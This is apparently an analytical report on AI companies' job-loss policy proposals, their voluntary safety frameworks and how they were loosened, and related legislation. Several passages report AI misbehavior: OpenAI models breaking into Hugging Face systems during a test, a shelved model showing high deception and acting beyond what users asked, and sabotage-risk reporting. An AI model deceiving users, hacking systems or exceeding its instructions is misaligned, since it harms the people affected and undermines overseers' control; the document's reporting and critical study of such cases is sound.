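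Self-regulation can work under these conditions, and the American nuclear industry is the usual example. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, who hardly competed with each other, and all of them knew that one more accident could end the industry. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to King and Lenox, it has twice passed a poor assessment to the commission, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. A trade association in a competitive industry would struggle to copy this, since American antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

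## AI developers' proposals for lost jobs

AI developers are proposing remedies for job losses that have mostly not happened yet, whereas regulators could already measure toxic emissions, salt intake and seat belt use when those industries made their promises. American unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

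Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Goldman Sachs economists cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The economists also estimate that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs beyond the normal trend since 2022, though that work ends when the buildings open. The monthly count of layoffs blamed on AI varies widely. It was 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and about 21,000 in November. The count depends on what companies choose to announce, and it leaves out jobs that employers don't fill.

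Most of the effect so far seems to come from reduced hiring. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide displacement in payroll records. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. These findings are descriptive and don't establish that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when the economists account for education. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects the wave of layoffs to arrive later.

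### OpenAI's paper

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a 13-page paper of policy ideas that its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared to the New Deal of the 1930s. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the ideas, calls them "intentionally early and exploratory". Of the 20 ideas listed in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, 11 concern the economy.

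The boldest proposal is a public wealth fund, which would buy stakes in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI says only that policymakers and AI companies should decide together how to seed it. Altman has been more specific elsewhere. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes his idea of an annual tax, payable in shares, of 2.5 percent of the market value of companies above a certain size.

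Under Altman's formula, a company worth $400 billion would give the fund $10 billion in shares in the first year, and after ten years the fund would own about 22 percent of the company. At a 4 percent return, the fund would need $6.75 trillion to pay $1,000 a year to each of America's roughly 270 million adults. A levy on companies worth $30 trillion would raise $750 billion a year, enough to reach that size in nine years. OpenAI's proposal sets no rate, so the same calculation can't be done for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) compares OpenAI's fund to Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money, but Alaska's constitution sets a minimum share of mineral royalties that the state must pay into its fund.

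OpenAI also suggests shifting taxes from wages towards capital by raising taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps taxing automated labour, but again gives no rates. Payroll taxes fund Social Security, the American state pension, so the programme would run short of money if machines did more of the work.

The next proposal is for benefits that increase automatically. The government would track unemployment and signs of displacement in particular regions and industries, and set thresholds in advance. Crossing a threshold would raise unemployment payments, wage insurance and other support, which would shrink again once conditions settled. Workers would not have to wait for Congress to act, but the timing of support would depend heavily on the measure used. If the threshold were 15,000 AI-related layoffs a month, benefits would have grown in May, shrunk by October and grown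 again in November.

For people who still have jobs, OpenAI wants governments to encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay while keeping output constant. If a trial succeeds, workers would keep the hours saved as a shorter week or paid time off, according to NDTV.

OpenAI committed to research grants of up to $100,000 each and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. It had recently raised $110 billion from investors. By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing whom to fund.

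### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an economic policy framework in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals by how bad unemployment gets.

At about 5 percent, the government would give more Americans investment accounts like the ones it now opens for newborns, and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. It would also fund wage insurance and training grants tied to employers, and give tax credits to firms that retrain staff instead of dismissing them. At about 10 percent, unemployment insurance would automatically last longer in every state. People who had used up their benefits, or who could not find a first job, would get monthly payments for basic needs.

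If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), a national fund with stakes in AI, and taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use. It says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further in an essay, writing that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income.

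Anthropic is unusually open about the weaknesses of its proposals. It reports discouraging results for wage insurance in Canada and Germany, and concedes that the investment accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon. A $1,000 deposit growing at 5 percent a year is worth about $2,400 after 18 years.

Anthropic would also support government rules that slow how quickly firms replace workers, once disruption outran the economy's ability to adapt. Among both companies' jobs proposals, this one comes closest to restricting the use of AI itself. Anthropic says the rules must cover every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

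But it would support them only at around 10 percent unemployment, a level the United States has reached three times since the Second World War, in the early 1980s, 2009 and 2020. Rising to that level from 4.1 percent would put about 10 million more people out of work. If 3 million young people would normally hold jobs of the kind Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, a 19 percent shortfall would be 570,000 people. Even if none of them found other work, national unemployment would rise by only a third of a percentage point. One generation of graduates could therefore suffer serious job losses for years without unemployment coming near Anthropic's threshold.

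Anthropic has put $200 million into a fund for research trials and evaluations of public policies, and announced another $150 million commitment at the same time. The $200 million is far more than anything OpenAI has offered for this purpose, but it pays for research on supporting workers, not for the support itself.

### Training that the companies pay for

The companies also run their own training schemes. OpenAI has a free academy that teaches people to use AI, online and in person, and in September 2025 it promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main backers, promised schools, colleges and charities $4 billion in cash and technology over five years, and aimed to help 20 million people earn credentials within two years. In July 2025 both companies joined Anthropic in funding a $23 million academy with the American Federation of Teachers,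 a union, which aims to train 400,000 teachers. Anthropic also trains its business customers' staff.

These targets count people trained or certified but don't measure whether they find work or earn more. The teachers' academy has under $60 to spend on each teacher. Like Google's internet safety lessons, such courses may well teach the intended skills, but a customer service worker who learns to use a chatbot still needs an employer who wants a person in the job. The sponsors gain new users for their products whether or not trainees find work.

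Neither OpenAI's paper nor Anthropic's framework endorses a particular bill. Most of the proposals would cost somebody other than the company making them, and for each there is a tougher version:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Stricter alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI) | Undecided | A compulsory levy at a fixed rate, such as Altman's 2.5% |
| Taxes on capital and automated labour (OpenAI) | Investors and companies, at no stated rate | A bill that sets a rate |
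| Benefits that expand automatically (OpenAI) | Taxpayers | The same benefits, funded by a tax on AI use |
| Trials of a 32-hour week (OpenAI) | Employers, with public incentives | A legal 32-hour standard |
| Investment accounts (Anthropic) | Government, perhaps with AI companies' shares | Compulsory transfers of shares |
| Wage insurance, training grants, longer unemployment benefits (Anthropic) | Taxpayers | A tax on AI use now, before a crisis |
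| Rules on the pace of displacement (Anthropic) | Employers and AI developers | The same rules at a lower threshold |
| AI courses and certificates (all three companies) | The companies | Legal limits on how employers use AI |

Lawmakers had already proposed some of these alternatives. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in 2024 that would phase in a 32-hour standard working week over four years and forbid employers to cut pay. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to stop employers from relying solely on software to dismiss or discipline workers, but the governor vetoed it. Brookings lists a tax on tokens, the units in which developers measure AI use, among the options under discussion in 2026.

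### The critics and the companies' answers

Sharon Goldman's article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, calling OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argues that changes this large need years of political work, and that a company that publishes proposals without doing that work gets the credit while nothing is regulated. He would rather the industry put its lobbyists and campaign money behind the agenda.

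Two writers in Tech Policy Press, an online journal, criticize the proposal on similar grounds. Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, objects in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* that OpenAI treats contributions to the fund as voluntary and merely encourages shorter weeks, whereas German carmakers have a 35-hour week because they signed binding agreements with unions. He adds that workers won the original New Deal against fierce resistance from companies.

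In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) worries that people might hesitate to support a law that cut AI companies' profits if everyone's dividend from the fund depended on those profits. The fund could then weaken demand for regulation even if it worked perfectly as a remedy. The size of the effect depends on what the fund buys. If AI companies made up a tenth of it and a new law halved their value, a $1,000 dividend would fall by about $50. If the fund held only AI companies, the dividend would fall by $500.

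In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, published by the magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) takes a free-market view and thinks OpenAI is asking for too much government. He praises its plan for benefits that follow workers from job to job, since tying health insurance to an employer makes it harder for workers to leave. But he argues that higher taxes on companies and capital gains would reduce research and investment in startups, and that governments with underfunded pension plans should not manage a giant fund. His demands conflict with Nemitz's, and the two agree only that OpenAI has not explained where the fund's money would come from.

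Other responses to OpenAI's paper were milder. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI the most interested party in the debate but thought the paper was a useful contribution, because most governments still treat AI as a purely technical matter. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said that senators had heard all of the ideas in forums in 2023 and 2024, and that there is no mechanism for carrying them out.

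OpenAI responds that it wanted to start a discussion. Altman said of the ideas, "Some will be good. Some will be bad." Amodei says he warns about job losses to give governments and businesses the best chance to adapt. Gardels, a sympathetic reader, argues that the companies' ideas deserve attention, even though the companies have an interest in the result, because politicians have produced nothing as comprehensive.

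A published plan for the government to carry out does not reduce the harm, unlike the voluntary cuts in the model by Maxwell and his colleagues. It could lower the demand for a law only if the public mistook the plan for progress, much as respondents in the nudge experiments overrated a mild policy.

### Does retraining work?

Both companies recommend training, and researchers have tested government training programmes since the 1980s. In the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, researchers randomly chose which of about 21,000 applicants could join the programme. Bloom and colleagues reported in 1997 that adults' earnings rose modestly, while young people who had left school gained little or nothing.

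A later trial in 28 areas tested the programmes that replaced it. Help from a career counsellor raised earnings, but the offer of money for training made no detectable difference to earnings or employment over the next 30 months. Anthropic cites this trial to support counselling, but lists subsidised retraining in the same proposal.

Thirty months may be too short a test, because people earn less while they study. Card, Kluve and Weber reviewed more than 200 studies from many countries in 2018 and found programmes had little effect on average at first, but more after two or three years. They also found programmes were more likely to help in recessions, which would support Anthropic's plan to expand training when unemployment is high.

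Training for a particular industry has done much better. Katz, Roth and colleagues examined four randomised evaluations and found that earnings rose by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training, mostly because trainees moved into better-paid industries. These programmes choose applicants carefully, teach skills that employers in the industry recognise, and help people find a job at the end. One of them, Year Up, takes people in their late teens and early twenties, so the poor results for young people in the JTPA study do not show that training fails young people in general.

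Choosing which industry to train people for is difficult. In WorkAdvance, one of the four evaluations, the best results came from Per Scholas, a New York charity that trained people for computer support jobs. Goldman Sachs now sees AI holding back employment in customer service and some technology jobs. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find work and tend to end up in AI-exposed jobs again. The strongest evidence for training comes from a period when employers wanted more of the workers being trained.

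Trials also cannot easily show whether trained people take jobs from untrained ones. If 300 people compete for 100 vacancies and a programme trains 100 of those people, its graduates may do far better than the rest while 200 people are still out of work. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues found in 2013, in a large experiment on job-search help in France, that the gains came partly from reducing the job prospects of people who had not received the help. Anthropic acknowledges that retraining and job matching may fail if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy.

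### Trade adjustment assistance

The closest American precedent for helping workers displaced by one identifiable cause is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and extended benefits for people who lost jobs to imports. In a federally funded evaluation published in 2012, participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year than similar unemployed workers. Selection bias may explain some of the gap, since participants' old skills may have been in less demand.

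In 2018 Hyman got round this by using the fact that some of the officials who decided which groups of workers qualified approved more applications than others, and that cases were assigned to them largely by chance. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the yearly advantage had almost vanished by the end. This suggests that retraining helped people through the shock without permanently raising their pay. Congress let the programme stop accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

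The programme also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over. If someone lost a $45,000 job and took one at $35,000, the government paid half the difference, $5,000 a year, for two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. Savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue covered the cost of the insurance. Wage insurance may be the best-supported of Anthropic's proposals, at least for older workers, but it cannot help graduates who have never had a job.

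### The cash trial Altman helped fund

Altman helped pay for one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash. OpenResearch, a non-profit he backed, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. It randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues published the first results on work in 2024. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. They did not find better jobs, and the researchers detected no clear increase in education overall. Recipients spent more on food, rent and helping relatives. Their stress fell and their food security improved in the first year, but these gains faded.

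The results will disappoint anyone who hoped that cash would let people train for better work. But recipients got $12,000 a year and their other income fell by only about $1,500, so they were more than $10,000 better off. If AI removed most jobs, the drop in working hours would matter much less, because the payments would be meant to replace wages that people could no longer earn. Participants also knew the payments would stop after three years, and people who expected them for life might cut their hours more.

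Alaska's dividend is permanent, though smaller. Jones and Marinescu found that it left total employment unchanged and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They think total employment held steady partly because everyone in the state receives the dividend, so the extra spending creates jobs that offset any drop in people's willingness to work. A trial that pays 1,000 people scattered over two states cannot have that effect.

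Neither study tests whether a government could afford such payments for everybody. Sending $1,000 a month to 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government now spends. Economists have begun to analyse the options. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), for example, examines taxing and owning capital.

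### What the companies lobby for

Leicht judges the companies by whether they spend money and lobby for what their papers propose. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, welcomed parts of OpenAI's paper but pointed to Leading the Future, a campaign fund that supports candidates friendly to the industry. Its biggest donor is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Calvin and the Tech Policy Press writers mostly describe fights over AI safety and oversight laws, and none of them cites a case of OpenAI opposing a bill on income support or a tax on capital. Their evidence shows that OpenAI resists binding rules on AI safety and oversight, which is a reason to doubt that it would accept them on income support or taxes.

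OpenAI's most specific tax request would lower taxes on AI infrastructure. In October 2025, it asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to data centres, server makers and electrical grid equipment. Six months later, it suggested relying more on taxes from capital. The two positions are compatible, since a government can subsidise construction and tax the eventual profits, but OpenAI gave a specific rate only for the credit.

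Congress had also moved against the idea. Its July 2025 tax law permanently let businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they buy it, while employers still owe payroll tax on wages. A company that wanted higher taxes on capital could have started by asking Congress to repeal that provision.

Anthropic's most immediate opportunity to act was a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in November 2025. It would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Seven months later, Anthropic called for reporting requirements on itself and other AI developers, as well as other firms, in a framework that does not mention the bill. Anthropic could have supported the bill with little sacrifice, and the reports would have given the government a count of displaced workers that did not depend on what employers chose to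 announce.

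## AI developers' voluntary safety commitments and how far they were kept

AI developers mostly ask governments to act on jobs, but their safety promises concern their own conduct, so outsiders can check whether they kept at least some of them.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use to run the model. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but nobody was responsible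 for checking that they did.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve companies now have one. A framework lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would trigger. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to add stronger protection against misuse and theft.

Anthropic published the first of the AI developers' safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. Under it, OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal group recommends what to do, executives can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee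 oversees them.

### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76 percent of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

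"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed they had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13, and the average was 53. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero, although some of those hardly develop models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them.

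Some of these scores are too generous, since companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling them. Others may be too harsh, because a company that guards its weights well but doesn't discuss its security would score zero. The researchers also couldn't tell which actions companies would have taken anyway. Evaluators found the same weakness in most pledges under England's Responsibility Deal.

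In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores are natural in a young field, but a company could reach 54 percent by adopting its rivals' best existing practices.

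Most frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. No company scored 25 percent or more on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and her colleagues graded the written commitments, so a company with careful engineers but a poor document would score badly.

### How the frameworks changed

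The newest outside measurement, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, follows the promises over time. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies, recording whether each became stronger or weaker and whether the company's own account of the revision would have told a reader about the change. These are the larger revisions from 2025 and 2026:

| Revision | Loosened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Changes a reader could not identify from the company's account |
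|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments loosened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When companies explained a revision, readers could not identify 64 percent of the changes from the explanation, or 30 percent if vague mentions count as identifying a change. Companies were more likely to omit changes that loosened commitments than changes that strengthened them.

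Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version of its safety framework dropped the number and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Outsiders will find it harder to argue about whether research has sped up "substantially" than about whether it has doubled in speed.

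Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide the changes, since people who write announcements may prefer to describe what is new. One weakness of the classification is that Zhu used Claude models to help with it, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. No second person checked the results independently. Two other Claude models reclassified a sample and labelled slightly fewer changes as loosening, but still a large majority.

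In its 2025 revision, OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The line drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reports. According to The Decoder, OpenAI would make such a change only if overall risk did not increase. That condition may not restrain it much, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second adds less risk, so each careless release makes the next easier to justify.

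### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its policy. It said that government action had been slow, and that the stronger safeguards in the old policy might be impossible without collective action. The research organisation RAND says the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly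 that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high.

Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a further argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. According to this argument, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

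Two weeks before releasing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to show that it had reduced the risks of a misaligned model to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the obligation, just as the obligation was about to become burdensome. Anthropic did continue to examine the problem. It had already published a voluntary report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, and the new policy requires risk reports every three to six months.

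Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and they think honesty is better than retaining a pledge the company would not follow. The pledge had always been conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards in some circumstances if competitors were less careful. Many people still thought it was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, which is the harmful case in Maxwell and his colleagues' model. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic really believes no company can act alone, it should campaign harder for regulation.

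In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates. It calls the goals non-binding and grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build a method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal is specific enough that outsiders could check it if they had the results, but only Anthropic has them.

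### Models that companies delayed or shelved

During an internal test in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out for a week. It then stopped training new models for two weeks to improve its safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company announced it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had Critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and later paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, some weeks late.

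OpenAI's delay of Astra is the clearest evidence that a published threshold can constrain a developer. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development for a Critical model, and the company accepted delays to put them in place. It was also preparing a new version of the framework at the time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so the threshold that slowed Astra may change.

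On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that it had already advertised as state of the art and planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

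Jain's reasons for holding back the model concerned its behavior, while the framework's thresholds mostly concern capabilities. The decision is therefore better evidence that internal tests can stop a launch than that the published promise stopped this one. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that deceives its users, just as members of Responsible Care had their own reasons to prevent accidents.

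In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its next model, and its chief executive said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delayed release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes delayed training.

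By then Anthropic's policy only left the company free to pause. It paused without the old pledge, so the pledge may have mattered less than its critics thought. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the six-week pause to cost the company much. An open-ended pause while rivals carried on would be a much harder test of its willingness to stop.

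Outsiders know about these decisions mainly because the companies announced them or journalists found out, and they cannot always establish even simpler facts. For example, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How SB 53 made the promises a legal duty

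California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

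The law grew out of voluntary practice. Anthropic had hoped from the start that policies like its own would inform legislation, and it counts SB 53 and similar rules in New York and the European Union among its successes. On this view, the voluntary promise became a legal minimum. Before 2026 a developer could drop its framework at any time, but large developers must now have one. Companies can still do more than the law requires. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the new laws, and says it will keep its older framework for practices that go beyond them.

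Others worry that the companies' promises set the upper limit on what regulation would require. Writing about AI regulation in general, Wong argued in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that governments that turn an industry's own rules into law risk locking in corporate goals ahead of the public good. The risk is greater when officials lack the technical knowledge to write their own rules.

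SB 53 gives some support to this view because it lets each company decide what to promise and makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests. Under SB 53, a delay like that might bring a fine, but a company that had promised to test "as appropriate" would be hard to fault for it.

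Zhu found no sign that requiring companies to justify changes has made revisions easier to follow. Readers could not identify 60 percent of the changes in three revisions made before the law took effect, and 67 percent of the changes in five made afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but the result is unsurprising because a company can explain why it rewrote a document without listing what it changed.

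SB 53 therefore sets minimum requirements for what companies must publish but leaves the strength of the safeguards largely to them. Those requirements would become the upper limit on regulation if lawmakers treated the matter as settled, or if a federal law overrode stricter state rules.

### What a compliance audit can see

Audits of AI developers' safety commitments, like the certification of chemical companies, cover procedures more than results. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests on time, appointed the staff it promised and published its reports. Anthropic has a third party review its main procedural commitments every year. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. Since April 2026, an independent trust that oversees Anthropic can also request a review.

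It is much harder to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Chevron can meter the carbon dioxide it injects at Gorgon, but no instrument measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. An auditor with complete access would face the same uncertainty and have to rely on the company's judgement or substitute their own.

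Auditors who compare a company's conduct with its current framework also miss any promise it has already dropped. Anthropic lists the changes to its separate legal compliance framework, but readers cannot check the list because the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions. Zhu would require developers to list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. The EU's AI Office could start making such lists itself, because companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must send the office each update within five business days.

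*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part, using standards the developers did not write. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting business by being lenient. Victims of misuse would lose a way to seek compensation from the developer, so the arrangement would be worthwhile for the public only if certification prevented more harm than the threat of those lawsuits does.

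## The AI safety laws that developers draft and support

Developers have also bargained with lawmakers over binding rules since 2023, and in 2026 one of them wrote a bill of its own.

### From licensing to lighter rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published a similar proposal that month, while Google preferred to rely on existing regulators. Licensing is a strict form of regulation because a company needs permission before it acts. It also shields licensed companies from new competitors, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking the sort of law that Stigler described.

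OpenAI was also lobbying for lighter rules in Europe. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had argued in a 2022 paper to EU officials that its general-purpose models were not "high-risk" in themselves. That label would have brought some of the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament did not apply the label to general-purpose models as a class, although it gave their makers other duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's paper mattered.

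Mistral, a French developer advised by a former digital minister, opposed binding duties too. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that makers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The final EU AI Act kept the binding duties and added heavier ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI said that such rules were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a proposed new agency and to punish companies for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing standards beforehand. Legislators made many of these changes, which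 weakened the bill but made Anthropic one of the few developers willing to speak up for it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

By 2025 the argument had moved to whether states should regulate AI at all. In March OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. House Republicans then proposed a ten-year freeze on state rules. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

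That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law that made safety frameworks compulsory. Anthropic said the law would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did, which made the law easy to support and limited how much it would change. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that copied industry practice became law. Lobbying could explain this, but legislators may also have preferred rules that had already been tried.

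### Campaign money

Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules in place of state ones. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on electing candidates who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier models. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who support safety rules.

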